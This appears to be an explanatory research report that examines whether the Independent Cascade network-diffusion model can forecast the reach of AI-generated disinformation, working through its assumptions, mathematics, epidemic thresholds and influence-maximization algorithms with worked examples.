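# Does the Independent Cascade Model Predict How Far AI-Generated Disinformation Spreads?

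## What the model is asked to forecast, and the five assumptions behind the forecast

The Independent Cascade model describes mathematically how something, such as a rumour or a new product, spreads from person to person through a network. It starts with a few people, and everyone who has the rumour or product gets one chance to pass it to each neighbour, with a fixed probability of success. Researchers have mostly used the model to choose which people a campaign should win over first. This report instead asks whether the model can forecast how many people a false AI-generated post will reach, given the accounts that first publish it.

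This section uses a British case to introduce its terms. In late 2025, videos circulated on Facebook and TikTok in which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, appeared to announce a £500 "Christmas decoration tax" and other measures that did not exist. According to *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025), an investigation by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, the videos usually combined old press-conference footage with a voice that was probably AI-generated.

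Suppose a Facebook page with 10,000 followers publishes the decoration-tax video. The platform counts a view each time the video appears on someone's screen (X, formerly Twitter, calls this an "impression"). Forty of the page's followers reshare the video to their own followers, twelve of whom reshare it again. These 52 reshares, and any later ones that descend from them, make up the post's cascade. Facebook's algorithm also shows the video to people who follow none of these accounts, by putting it in their ranked feed, the list of posts that a platform picks for each user, partly from accounts the user does not follow.

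In the model, the page is a seed, an account that is active from the start. The 52 accounts that reshared are also active, but a follower who watched to the end and did nothing is not. The activation probability is the chance that one account's reshare leads a given follower to reshare too. If the page's followers are all alike, we can estimate their activation probability at about 0.4 per cent, because 40 out of 10,000 reshared.

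### Views, reshares and persuasion

People who ask how far a post spread may mean its views, its reshares, its movement to other platforms, or the beliefs it changed.

Posts get far more views than reshares. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that users of X had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, a system in which volunteers attach corrections to posts. Together the posts drew more than 168 billion impressions and 115 million reposts, or very roughly 1,500 impressions for each repost. The two counts also do not always rise together. With follower numbers and many other factors held equal, posts from verified accounts drew more impressions but fewer reposts than posts from unverified accounts. A view count also overstates reach, the number of accounts that see a post, when the same account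 sees it more than once.

A ratio can't reliably convert views into shares, or shares into views, unless both counts come from the same sample. For the British videos, Full Fact counted 8.4 million views on dozens of videos from eight accounts, and at least 163,000 shares of 45 separate claims from a different sample of accounts. The resulting ratio of about 52 views per share is meaningless because of this mismatch.

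The evidence on movement between platforms is thinner. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 pieces of content that AI had, or may have, generated or altered, and that the same charity had fact-checked between January 2025 and March 2026. The content commonly spread across several platforms. They consider their audience figures almost certainly too low, because the big platforms restrict researchers' access to audience data and encrypted messaging apps provide little data to measure. Movement between platforms is also hard to trace as a cascade, because a video downloaded from TikTok and uploaded to X leaves no reshare and looks on X like a new post with a new seed.

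How many people see a claim is also a separate question from how many believe it. Of the 112 pieces, 22 drew a million views or more, but over half of those had little or no potential to cause harm by the study's test, which asks how false a claim is, whether enough people believe it, and whether believers could and would act on it. A fake video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman seemed to defect to Reform UK got only around 2,000 views, yet the story came up at Prime Minister's Questions. The number of believers needed to cause harm also depends on the type of harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that a boycott big enough to hurt a large retailer needs tens of thousands of people to act, while the shooting that followed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory in the United States needed one.

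Of these four quantities, the Independent Cascade model counts reshares when it is applied to posts. An account becomes active by resharing because the model gives every newly active account a chance to activate its neighbours, and an account that only sees a post passes nothing on to its followers. The mathematics would also allow an account to count as active once it had seen the post, but the activation rule would then make little sense. Views have to be calculated in a further step. The model leaves out belief, so a forecast of large reach does not imply that anyone will change their mind.

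### False posts and the question of intent

Calling a message disinformation is a claim about motive. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), a survey of 409 laws and policies, defines misinformation as false or misleading information that people share without malicious intent, and disinformation as false or misleading information that someone creates or spreads deliberately, to deceive, manipulate or advance an agenda. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues define disinformation by knowledge instead, as false information that the people who make and spread it know to be false. Under either definition, one cascade can contain both. The person who made the decoration-tax video knew there was no such tax, but a pensioner who passed it on in alarm may have believed it.

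AI-generated disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes with generative AI and spreads in order to deceive. Not all AI-generated content is disinformation. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) gives the example of a synthetic video that animates medical data for teaching, and identifies disinformation by the intent to deceive, whatever tool produced the content.

Few datasets can show why people posted. Drolsbach and colleagues started from posts with a Community Note that other users had rated helpful, then had a language model read the notes and mark a post as AI-generated if a note described it that way. Neither step identifies a poster's motive. Full Fact suspected that the makers of the British videos wanted a share of the platforms' payments for popular content, but could not confirm it. The Facebook accounts did not reply, neither TikTok nor Meta clarified whether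 the accounts were earning money, and some people may have shared the claims in good faith. Whether AI was used can also be uncertain. In just 33 of the 112 British cases, the fact-checkers stated without qualification that AI had played a part, and in another 13 they wrote "almost certainly" or something close to it.

The Independent Cascade model has no variable for motive, so it can forecast spread without information about why people share a post. A paid operative's reshare counts the same as a worried pensioner's. Motive still matters indirectly, because someone who is set on deceiving the public may keep adding accounts and posts, while someone who made an honest mistake would not.

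### A model built for marketing

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos named the independent cascade model in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003). They credited marketing research by Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, who had used the model in 2001 to study how word of mouth spreads a new product. Their own question came from the computer scientists Pedro Domingos and Matt Richardson. If a company knows who influences whom and can afford only a few free samples, who should get them so that the most people end up with the product? Researchers call this problem influence maximization.

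Kempe and colleagues define the influence of a set of seeds as the expected number of active people once the process has stopped. They also let each person carry a weight, for cases where some customers are worth more than others. In their example, a textbook publisher weights each college teacher by the number of students in the class. Weights can also be used to make a rough estimate of views from reshares. If each account's weight is its follower count, the calculation gives the expected number of follower feeds that the post could enter, counting a person twice if they follow two accounts that reshared it.

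For two decades, researchers have kept the marketer's point of view. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, place the model in a family with epidemic models and models in which people copy the majority around them. They list three questions researchers use such models to answer about virality: which people a campaign with a fixed budget should choose, how few initial adopters are enough for an opinion to go viral, and, if everyone adopts the opinion independently with the same probability, how high that probability must be before a viral cascade is likely. These questions suit a planner who controls how the spread starts, but a fact-checker or election official who comes across a fake video has no such control and wants to know how far that video will spread.

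### Four forecasts of increasing difficulty

Forecasting spread may mean predicting any of four things. From easiest to hardest, they are which seeds produce larger cascades, the average cascade size, the distribution of cascade sizes, and the size of one particular cascade.

Ranking seeds requires the least accuracy. To decide whether the decoration-tax video would go further from a gardening page or from a page for angry motorists, the forecaster only has to get the order of the two predicted sizes right, even if both sizes are wrong. If every activation probability in the calculation is twice its true value, the order will often still be right, although the predicted sizes may be badly off. Forecasting the average size, which Kempe and colleagues call "influence", also requires the overall level of the probabilities to be right.

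Averages can also mislead, since cascade sizes may be very unequal. If 99 of a hundred fake videos get ten reshares each and one gets 9,010, the average is 100 reshares, although no video got close to that number. An official who worries about rare large cascades needs the distribution of sizes, which shows that one video in a hundred passed 5,000.

The hardest task is predicting which of the hundred posts will take off. The model treats each chance to spread as a random draw, so even if every probability is exactly right, it gives a range of possible sizes for a single post. Results on real data are consistent with this. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), the best model for forecasting the size of Twitter retweet cascades before they began explained less than half of the variance.

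A cascade's size is easier to forecast once it has started to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) forecasts whether a cascade that already has a certain number of reshares will double. Much of the forecasting work in *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) also predicts a cascade's later size from its early part. But the opening question calls for a forecast from the post and its seeds alone, with no early reshares. The survey also separates forecasts of a whole cascade from forecasts of what one user will do. The Independent Cascade model can supply both, because each simulated run ends with a list of active accounts.

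### The forecast as an argument

The forecast depends on five assumptions. If all five hold for a false post, the forecaster can simulate the model many times and use the average number of active accounts as the expected number of reshares. The number of accounts that follow at least one active account is then the most people the post can reach.

1. The seeds are few and fixed in advance. A company with a budget for free samples meets this condition without trying, since samples cost money and the company decides who gets them. For the decoration-tax video it means that the pages that first publish it form a short list, and that nobody adds to the list once the spread is under way. A person who can generate another version at almost no cost has little reason to stop at the first few.

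2. Activation probabilities are fixed, and the forecaster can know them. Each link from an account to a follower has its own probability, which Kempe and colleagues treat as a parameter of the system, something the user of the model supplies. A network with a million follower links therefore needs a million numbers, unless the forecaster decides that many links are alike. The numbers must also describe the post in question, so probabilities from holiday photographs will do for a fake tax announcement only if people reshare both at the same rate.

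3. Each exposure is one independent chance. A follower who gets the video from five friends gets five separate chances to be won over, and the fifth friend has neither more nor less effect for coming after the other four. At 0.4 per cent a time, the probability that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.996⁵, or just under 2 per cent.

4. Posts travel only along known links. The forecaster has a map of who follows whom, and the video moves along that map and nowhere else. This premise leaves out ranked feeds, copies that people upload again on another platform, messages in private groups, and newspaper stories about the video. It also does the work of turning reshares into reach: if posts move only along known links, nobody outside the active accounts and their followers can see them.

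5. Posts do not affect one another's spread. Full Fact checked 45 claims of the same kind in about three months. Under this premise a forecaster can run the model 45 times, once for each claim, and add up the expected reshares. The tenth fake announcement neither takes attention from the ninth nor makes the eleventh easier to believe.

The five assumptions are together sufficient for an accurate forecast, but a forecast can also be accurate when one of them is false, because errors can cancel. Suppose a forecaster leaves out the people who see the video in a ranked feed and happens to set the activation probabilities too high by about the right amount. The predicted total will match the real one until the platform changes its algorithm or the video's maker changes tactics, and the earlier accuracy would not reveal the problem. A test of the forecast therefore has to check each assumption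 as well as the total.

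## How the Independent Cascade model works

A forecaster needs a network, a probability for every link in it, and a list of seeds. The network is a directed graph, in which accounts are called nodes and the one-way links between them are called edges. If Beth follows Adam, an edge runs from Adam to Beth, because Adam's posts travel in that direction. Each edge from an account u to an account v has an activation probability, p(u,v), between 0 and 1. Two people who follow each other have an edge in each direction, and the two probabilities can differ. For example, a fan may reshare a singer's posts every day while the singer never reshares the fan's.

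### The procedure

The spread happens in rounds.

1. In round 0 the seeds are active and all other accounts are inactive.
2. In each later round, every account that became active in the round before makes one attempt on each follower who is still inactive. The attempt of u on v succeeds with probability p(u,v), whatever the results of all other attempts.
3. A follower becomes active if at least one attempt succeeds, and makes its own attempts in the next round.
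4. The process ends in the first round that adds no active account.

Active accounts stay active, but each has only one round in which to pass the post on. The decoration-tax page makes all its attempts in round 1, and in round 2 the 40 accounts that reshared make attempts on their own followers. *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (2026) points out that the process on a network of n accounts ends within n rounds, because every round except the last adds at least one account. A round has no fixed length. A reshare after five minutes and a reshare after three days both count as one step, so this form of the model forecasts how many accounts reshare but not how soon.

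*Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model* (Požar and Krész, 2026) describes a generalised version of the model in which each seed account becomes active at the start only with some probability. This version would suit a campaign that pays a hundred people to post a video and expects some of them not to post it.

### Flipping the coins in advance

An edge carries at most one attempt during the cascade, and Kempe and colleagues built their analysis on this fact. One flip of a biased coin decides whether u gets v to reshare, and the outcome is the same whether the flip happens when u becomes active or before the post exists. We can therefore flip the coins for all edges first, call the successful edges "live", and delete the rest. The accounts that end up active are exactly those that the seeds can reach along live edges.

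Any given cascade is equally likely under both versions. They also agree on timing. In *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (2026), the accounts active after t rounds are those that a seed can reach through at most t live edges. Once the coins are flipped, the cascade is fixed and the forecaster only has to trace paths. The round-by-round procedure doesn't specify whose attempt comes first when two newly active accounts share a follower, but the order doesn't matter because both results are already determined.

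This picture relies on the third of the five assumptions, that each exposure is one independent chance. If Beth's probability of resharing a video after Adam did so depended on how many other friends had already shown it to her, nobody could flip the coin for Adam and Beth without first knowing what those friends did.

### An example with four accounts

Suppose B and C both follow A, and D follows both B and C. The edges from A to B and from A to C have probability 0.5, and the edges from B to D and from C to D have probability 0.4. Account A is the only seed.

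B and C each become active with probability 0.5. The post can reach D through B or through C. Each route needs two live edges, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The routes share no edges, so they succeed or fail independently, and both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. D therefore becomes active with probability 0.36. The expected number of active accounts is the sum of the four accounts' probabilities, 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.36 = 2.36.

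The figure of 2.36 accounts is an average over cascades of different sizes. The four edges can be live or deleted in 16 combinations, whose probabilities give the full distribution of sizes. A stays alone in 25 per cent of cascades, two accounts end up active in 30 per cent, three in 29 per cent, and all four in 16 per cent.

Adding the probabilities of the two routes to D gives 0.4 instead of 0.36, which raises the total to 2.4. The sum is too high because it counts D twice in the 4 per cent of cases in which both routes are live. The error is small with four accounts, but the need to avoid double counting makes the total hard to compute for large networks.

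### The branching factor

A rough forecast doesn't need the details of the network. If every account has F followers and every edge has the same activation probability p, a seed causes F × p new reshares on average, and each account that reshares causes F × p more. This number is the branching factor, R = Fp.

The average number of newly active accounts is 1 in round 0, R in round 1, R² in round 2, and so on, so the average total is S = 1 + R + R² + …. The terms after the first add up to R × S, so S = 1 + R × S, which gives S = 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. If each account has 100 followers and the activation probability is 0.4 per cent, R is 0.4 and one seed yields an average of 1.67 active accounts, including itself. The average rises to 5 at 0.8 per cent, 10 at 0.9 per cent and 100 at 0.99 per cent.

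The decoration-tax page has far more followers than the people who reshare its video, so a forecaster should treat its first round separately. Forty accounts reshared the video directly and twelve more reshared it from them, which suggests that each later reshare leads to an average of R = 12/40 = 0.3 new ones. The 40 direct reshares should therefore grow to a total of 40/(1 − 0.3), or about 57, five more than the 52 so far. At an activation probability of 0.4 per cent, R = 0.3 corresponds to resharers with about 75 followers each.

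When followers overlap, the formula gives an upper limit on the average cascade size, because some attempts reach accounts that are already active. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié proved that the average cannot exceed 1/(1 − R) per seed in any network where everyone has the same number of mutual links. Many posts may still get no reshares. With 100 followers and p = 0.8 per cent, 45 per cent of posts get none, even though the average cascade has five accounts.

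### Above the threshold

The formula does not work at R = 1, because each round is on average as large as the last and the sum is infinite. If each account has F followers, R reaches 1 at p = 1/F. Above this threshold, the rounds tend to grow until the cascade starts to run out of inactive accounts.

Draief and colleagues give the final size for large networks with links placed at random. If a large outbreak happens, it activates a share g of all accounts, where g solves g = 1 − e^(−Rg). The equation holds because an account then receives Rg successful attempts on average and stays inactive only if it receives none, which has probability e^(−Rg). The equation gives 18 per cent of the network at R = 1.1, 58 per cent at R = 1.5, and 80 per cent at R = 2.

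Even above the threshold, a single seed may not start a large outbreak. In these networks, the probability that it does is also g. At R = 1.5 on a million accounts, 42 per cent of cascades stop after a few reshares and the other 58 per cent reach about 583,000 accounts. The average size is about 340,000, but almost no cascade ends near that size.

### Unequal follower counts

Accounts differ in how many followers they have, so estimating spread from the average can be badly misleading. Kempe and colleagues ran the model on a network of 10,748 physicists, with links between about 53,000 pairs who had written papers together, so the average physicist had just under ten co-authors. With p = 1 per cent, R is about 0.1, so a seed should activate about 0.1 others, but in the simulations each seed activated about three. With p = 10 per cent, R is close to 1, which would put the network roughly at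 the threshold, but one well-chosen seed activated almost 25 per cent of it.

Part of the gap arose because Kempe and colleagues chose good seeds, some with more than 100 links, and counted repeated collaborations as extra links. The rest arose because links are unevenly distributed. People with many links are more likely to receive what is spreading, and they then pass it to more people. The accounts in a cascade are therefore better connected than the average account.

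Draief and colleagues found that, in one family of random networks with very unequal link counts, the threshold is the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number of links. Suppose 99 per cent of accounts have 10 links and 1 per cent have 1,000. The average is 19.9, and if every account had that many links, the threshold would be about 5 per cent. The average of the squared numbers is 10,099, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.2 per cent, 25 times lower.

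For networks in general, the threshold is p = 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links. To see what λ₁ measures, suppose every account starts with the number 1, and at each step its number becomes the sum of its neighbours' numbers. If everyone has F neighbours, the numbers grow F-fold at each step. In an unequal network, the growth per step, averaged over many steps, also settles at a fixed value, which is λ₁. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the same rule for diseases, with the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate in place of p. An account in the Independent Cascade model has one round to pass a post on, so its recovery rate is 1 and the ratio is just p. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) adds that λ₁ cannot exceed the number of links of the best-connected account, which fits the intuition that hubs keep epidemics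 going.

Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, showed that for a wide range of epidemic models, this threshold depends on the network only through λ₁. When a few accounts have very many links, λ₁ increases with the link count of the most connected account, so the threshold falls towards zero as the network grows.

The rule reliably predicts when cascades will stay small, but not when they will grow large. Draief and colleagues proved that when p is below 1/λ₁, the average cascade from a few seeds reaches a vanishing share of a large network. Above 1/λ₁, a large cascade is possible but may not happen. In a ring where each account has two neighbours, λ₁ is 2, so the threshold is 0.5 and p = 0.9 is well above it. But the cascade can spread only to the left and right, and it stops once it has failed in both directions. It reaches about 19 accounts on average,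 even in a ring of a million.

The choice of seed also matters. In a star network, every follower is linked only to the hub. If the hub has 10,000 followers and all links are mutual, λ₁ is 100 and the threshold is 1 per cent. At p = 0.5 per cent, seeding the hub gives 51 active accounts on average, while seeding one follower gives about 1.3.

Most of these theorems concern mutual links, as in a friendship network, but on X or TikTok following need not be mutual. A celebrity with ten million followers who never reshares anyone can start a large cascade but cannot enlarge someone else's, so the account does not lower the threshold. Węgrzycki, Pacuk and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Cascade Sizes Follow a Power-Law?*, found that popular Twitter accounts very rarely retweeted unpopular ones.

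The same researchers simulated cascades on the Twitter follower graph with a single activation probability for every edge, which makes a post as likely to spread from an ordinary user to a celebrity as the reverse. The simulated cascades either stayed below 100 accounts or became extremely large, whereas real Twitter cascades also came in sizes in between. Węgrzycki and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 1.34 per cent of simulated cascades passed 2,500 accounts, compared with 0.008 per cent of real ones. They conclude that the follower graph poorly represents the routes posts take.

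### Computing the expected spread

For the four accounts above, we got the exact answer by going through 16 combinations of live and deleted edges. Each additional edge doubles the number of combinations, so 100 edges have about 10³⁰. Kempe and colleagues left open whether a faster exact method exists. Chen, Wang and Wang (2010) showed in *Scalable Influence Maximization for Prevalent Viral Marketing in Large-Scale Social Networks* that finding the exact answer is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of counting problems. Nobody knows a fast method for solving any #P-hard problem exactly.

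The proof starts from a problem known to be #P-hard, which is to count the ways of deleting edges from a network that still leave a path from account s to account t. If every activation probability is one half, every way of deleting edges is equally likely, so the chance that seed s activates t is the number of ways that leave a path divided by the number of all ways. Adding a new account that follows only t, and that t activates with probability 1, raises the expected spread by exactly the chance that t is active. Anyone who could compute expected spread quickly could therefore solve the counting problem quickly too.

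In practice, researchers estimate the spread by simulation. A computer flips all the coins, counts the accounts that the seeds reach, repeats this many times and takes the average. Kempe and colleagues used 10,000 runs for each set of seeds and found the quality comparable to that of 300,000 or more. Požar and Krész calculate that after 10,000 runs, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of one account's activation probability is at most half a percentage point. Halving this error takes four times as many runs. The error in the total number of accounts reached can be much larger, because cascade sizes vary more than a yes-or-no result. For the hundred fake videos described earlier, whose average of 100 reshares came mostly from a single video, an estimate of that average from 10,000 runs has a standard error of about 9 reshares.

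Simulation becomes slow when someone needs many forecasts, for instance to compare thousands of possible seeds. Požar and Krész compared faster methods that calculate each account's probability directly. The simplest treats a follower's neighbours as independent and, in each round, combines their chances the same way as in the calculation of D's 0.36. If Adam and Beth follow each other, this creates an echo, in which Adam's chance of being active raises Beth's, and a round later Beth's raises Adam's, although Adam cannot have caused his own reshare. Dynamic message passing removes the echo by calculating Adam's chance from the chance that Beth would be active in a network without Adam. The second-order version that Požar and Krész propose leaves out the last two accounts on the path, which also stops echoes around a triangle of friends.

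The researchers tested the methods using 1,140 problems on seven real networks of 7,115 to 82,168 accounts. The second-order method had a median error of 0.0073, or about 0.7 percentage points in an account's activation probability. It took 0.57 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for simulation. The first-order method had an error of 0.0092 and took 0.04 seconds. These times exclude preparing the triangles, and the researchers first tuned each method on similar problems they had already simulated.

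Some of the remaining error comes from routes that share early edges. If we put a new seed Z in front of account A in the four-account example, with an edge of probability 0.5 from Z to A, D's true chance is half of 0.36, or 0.18. Message passing gives 0.19 because it treats B and C as independent, although both depend on A. Požar and Krész proved that message passing never underestimates an account's chance.

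The tests are less informative about a single fake video, which may start from one page. The smallest seed sets were 1 per cent of the network, about 820 accounts in the largest one, and the second-order method's error was over four times higher there than with 20 per cent as seeds. The error is also measured over the seeds, which every method gets right by definition, so part of the improvement with more seeds is automatic.

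Faster computation does not make the inputs more accurate. Požar and Krész had no data on how often the accounts reshared, so they assigned the activation probabilities by rule, for instance the same value on every edge, and then measured how closely each method reproduced the spread that those values imply. Kempe and colleagues also set their probabilities by hand and said that they did not address how to infer real ones. If the forecaster of the decoration-tax video enters 0.4 per cent where the truth is 0.2, the forecast will be wrong even if the calculation is exact. The new methods might help indirectly, because several of them let a computer work out how the forecast changes with each probability. This is useful for fitting probabilities to observed cascades, though Požar and Krész did not try it.

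### Related models and a shared name

The model that researchers most often pair with the Independent Cascade model is the linear threshold model. It grew out of work by Granovetter and Schelling on how people respond to the number of others who have already acted. Each account gives a weight to every account it follows, and the weights add up to at most 1. It also draws a personal threshold at random between 0 and 1, and becomes active once the weights of its active neighbours add up to that threshold. (The threshold of the earlier paragraphs belongs to a whole network and is a different quantity.)

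Suppose the probabilities in the four-account example are instead weights in the linear threshold model. If only B is active, D becomes active with probability 0.4 in both models. If B and C are both active, the linear threshold model gives D a chance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, compared with 0.64 for two independent attempts in the Independent Cascade model. The expected number of active accounts rises from 2.36 to 2.4. Because thresholds are random, a single active friend is often enough to activate an account, even though the name "linear threshold" suggests that several are needed. Kempe and colleagues showed that both models are special cases of one general model, and noted in the 2015 journal version of their paper that the two are not equivalent.

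The SIR model of epidemics is more similar to the Independent Cascade model. It sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered, which correspond to inactive accounts, newly active accounts, and accounts that have used up their attempts. Draief and colleagues use the Reed-Frost model, one of the first random versions studied in depth, in which an infected person has one time step to infect each neighbour with a fixed probability. This is the same as the Independent Cascade model with the same p on every edge. In other versions, the infection lasts a random time. Someone who is ill for longer is more likely to infect every contact, so the attempts are no longer independent. Many SIR calculations also leave out the network and assume that everyone can meet everyone else.

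The Bass model, which marketers fit to sales of new products, has no network. As Prakash and colleagues describe it, every adopter is equally likely to influence every non-adopter, with further parameters for pricing and marketing. It produces a curve of total adoption over time, so it can forecast how many phones a company will sell by next year but cannot compare two possible seeds. Unlike the Independent Cascade model, it lets people adopt because of advertising, even if none of their contacts have adopted.

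Economists use the term "information cascade" for a situation in which sensible people ignore what they know and follow others. Suppose people choose one after another between two restaurants. Each has a private hint about which is better and can see all the earlier choices. If the first two pick the same restaurant, the third has good reason to follow them even if her own hint favours the other one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the crowd can settle on the worse restaurant even when most private hints favour the better one. The Independent Cascade model includes neither private hints nor reasons for anyone's choice. Computer scientists often use "information cascade" to mean a chain of reshares, as in the title of the survey of cascade forecasting discussed earlier.

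## Choosing the accounts that start the spread

Researchers who study influence maximization take for granted the first of the five assumptions, that the seeds are few and fixed in advance. Given a network, an activation probability for every edge and a budget of k seeds, they look for the k accounts that together have the largest expected spread.

There are too many possible sets of seeds to check them all. In the experiments of Kempe and colleagues, there are about 6 × 10³³ ways to pick ten seeds from 10,748 physicists. Kempe and colleagues also proved that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that always found it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The practical question is therefore how close to the best set a fast method can get.

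### Diminishing returns

The best choice of seeds depends on how much each one adds to the expected spread, which in turn depends on which accounts are already seeds. In the four-account network, B and C follow A, D follows both B and C, and the probabilities are 0.5 on A's edges and 0.4 on the edges to D. If B is the only seed, the expected spread is 1.4, which is 1 for B itself plus 0.4 for the chance that B activates D. If A is already a seed, adding B raises the expected spread by only 0.66, because A has a 50 per cent chance of activating B anyway. B adds 0.62 if A and C are already seeds, and 0.5 if A, C and D are.

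A function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding an account to a small set of seeds raises the total by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Kempe and colleagues proved that expected spread in the Independent Cascade model is always submodular. In their proof, they flip the coins in advance, which determines the live edges. A new seed then adds the accounts that it can reach along live edges and that no existing seed can reach. Enlarging the set of existing seeds cannot increase the number of these accounts. This holds for every outcome of the coin flips, so it also holds for the average.

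The property depends on how people respond to repeated exposure. Suppose D reshares only after both B and C have done so. Then seeding B alone activates nobody else, but adding C also activates D, so the second seed adds more than the first. Kempe and colleagues showed that if accounts have fixed thresholds of this kind, no fast method can guarantee any useful fraction of the best spread on every network, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

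### The greedy algorithm and its 63 per cent

The greedy algorithm starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the account that raises the expected spread most. In the four-account network, it picks A first and then B or C, which gives an expected spread of 3.02, the highest possible with two seeds.

The greedy algorithm can also miss the best set. Suppose it has to choose two of three pages, X, Y and Z, and twelve people reshare everything they see. Six of them follow Y, the other six follow Z, and X has four followers from each group. X would activate nine accounts, including itself, while Y or Z would activate seven, so the algorithm chooses X first. Adding Y or Z then activates only three more accounts, for a total of 12. Choosing Y and Z would have activated 14.

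Diminishing returns limit how bad such a mistake can be. Suppose the best k seeds have an expected spread of 100 and the greedy set has reached 40. Adding all of the best k seeds to the greedy set would raise its spread by at least 60. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those seeds alone must sum to at least 60, so at least one seed would add at least 60/k. The algorithm picks the account with the largest gain and therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap at every step.

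After k steps, the greedy set falls short of the best possible expected spread by at most a fraction (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. That limit is 25 per cent for two seeds and 35 per cent for ten, and it never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The greedy set therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best expected spread. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher had already proved this for submodular functions in general. In practice the guarantee is very slightly weaker, because a computer has to estimate the spread by simulation. Kempe and colleagues also proved that beating 63 per cent on every network is NP-hard.

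Simulating every candidate at every step is slow on a large network. Reverse influence sampling, which Borgs, Brautbar, Chayes and Lucier introduced in 2014, avoids this by working backwards. The computer picks an account at random, traces edges back from it, keeping each edge with its activation probability, and records the set of accounts it finds. Any account in the set would have activated the starting account if it had been a seed. After many draws, the computer greedily picks k accounts, trying to cover as many sets as possible. *Multi-Round Influence Maximization* (2018) explains why this works: the expected spread of any seeds equals the number of accounts times the chance that a random set contains at least one of the seeds. In the four-account network, A appears in 59 per cent of the sets, so its expected spread is 4 × 0.59 = 2.36, as before. The original method's running time grows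 with both k and the size of the network. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (Seddighin, 2026) removes the dependence on k and keeps essentially the same guarantee.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The 63 per cent is a share of the best spread in the model, under the probabilities the planner entered. If the planner enters 1 per cent for every edge, while followers of a motoring page really reshare tax stories at 3 per cent and followers of a gardening page at 0.1 per cent, the algorithm may choose the gardening page and still meet its guarantee. The percentage also does not show how many accounts will reshare, since 63 per cent of the best spread may be twenty accounts or twenty thousand.

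A forecaster can still use the guarantee to set an upper limit on average spread. If the greedy algorithm finds ten seeds with an expected spread of 1,000, no ten seeds on that network can average more than about 1,580. This would help an official who can guess how many pages will publish a fake video but not which ones. A single cascade can exceed the limit, and the limit is reliable only if the model's transmission probabilities are accurate.

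Aral and Dhillon (2018) tested what happens to the choice of seeds when the activation probabilities are wrong. Earlier field studies had found that some people are more influential than others, that some are more easily influenced, and that neither group is scattered at random through a network. Aral and Dhillon gave each account one value for influence and one for susceptibility and derived the activation probabilities from them. They built eight variants that differed in, for example, whether influential people cluster together. For each variant, on six real and six synthetic networks, they chose up to 100 seeds using the variant's own probabilities and again using standard settings, such as 10 per cent on every edge. They then compared how far cascades from the two sets spread under that variant.

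In the Independent Cascade model, the standard seeds, chosen with a 10 per cent transmission probability on every edge, produced 12.5 per cent less spread on average than the better seeds, and only 15.4 per cent of the standard seeds were also in the better set. Averaged across cascade and threshold models, including a comparison with randomly assigned values, the shortfall was 21.7 per cent and the overlap 19.8 per cent. The better seeds had fewer connections than the standard ones, and their contacts were more closely linked to one another.

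A computer assigned the influence values in these tests, following patterns from the field studies, so they are not measurements of the people in the twelve networks. The seeds chosen with the right probabilities were bound to spread further, so only the margin is informative. That margin is fairly reassuring for a forecaster. Two sets that shared about one seed in seven differed by only an eighth in spread, which suggests that many different sets do almost equally well. By comparison, in the branching calculation for accounts with 100 followers, raising the activation probability from 0.8 to 0.9 per cent doubled the average cascade.

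### A few more seeds at random

If many sets do almost equally well, careful selection may not be worth the effort. Kempe and colleagues found a hint of this in the physicists' network. With an activation probability of 10 per cent, random seeds did better than both the best-connected and the most central people once there were more than 12 seeds. The first well-connected seed was very likely to activate the other well-connected people, so seeding them as well added almost nothing. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) similarly conclude from three studies that targeting people with many ties may fail when those people cluster together.

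*Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) shows that in the Independent Cascade model, across a broad range of random networks, either a slightly larger set of randomly chosen seeds spreads further than the optimal set, or even the optimal set does not spread far. A 2018 draft compares random seeding with an "omniscient" planner who knows beforehand which attempts will succeed. No real planner could do better, so the number of extra random seeds needed to match this planner is an upper limit on the value of knowing the network.

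For networks with links placed at random, the condition is that the branching factor R is above 1. Most of the accounts that a post can reach then lie in one giant cluster joined by live edges, and a seed anywhere in the cluster is enough to reach the rest. At R = 1.5, a random seed has a 58 per cent chance of landing in the cluster, so five random seeds all miss it about 1.3 per cent of the time. In simulations on 1,000 accounts at this R, the reach of seven random seeds came within 5 per cent of that of five omniscient ones. On part of the Facebook network with nearly 4,000 accounts and an activation probability of 5 per cent, ten random seeds did better than eleven chosen by a standard measure of centrality.

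Large hubs can make careful selection less important in this model. For example, if a hub has many contacts, the links are mutual and the activation probability is one half, seeding the hub activates about half the network. A random seed is almost certainly one of the contacts, but it has an even chance of activating the hub, and five random seeds together have a 97 per cent chance. Akbarpour and colleagues proved that if a few accounts have enough of the links, a few more random seeds are enough to make up for the lack of careful selection at any fixed activation probability.

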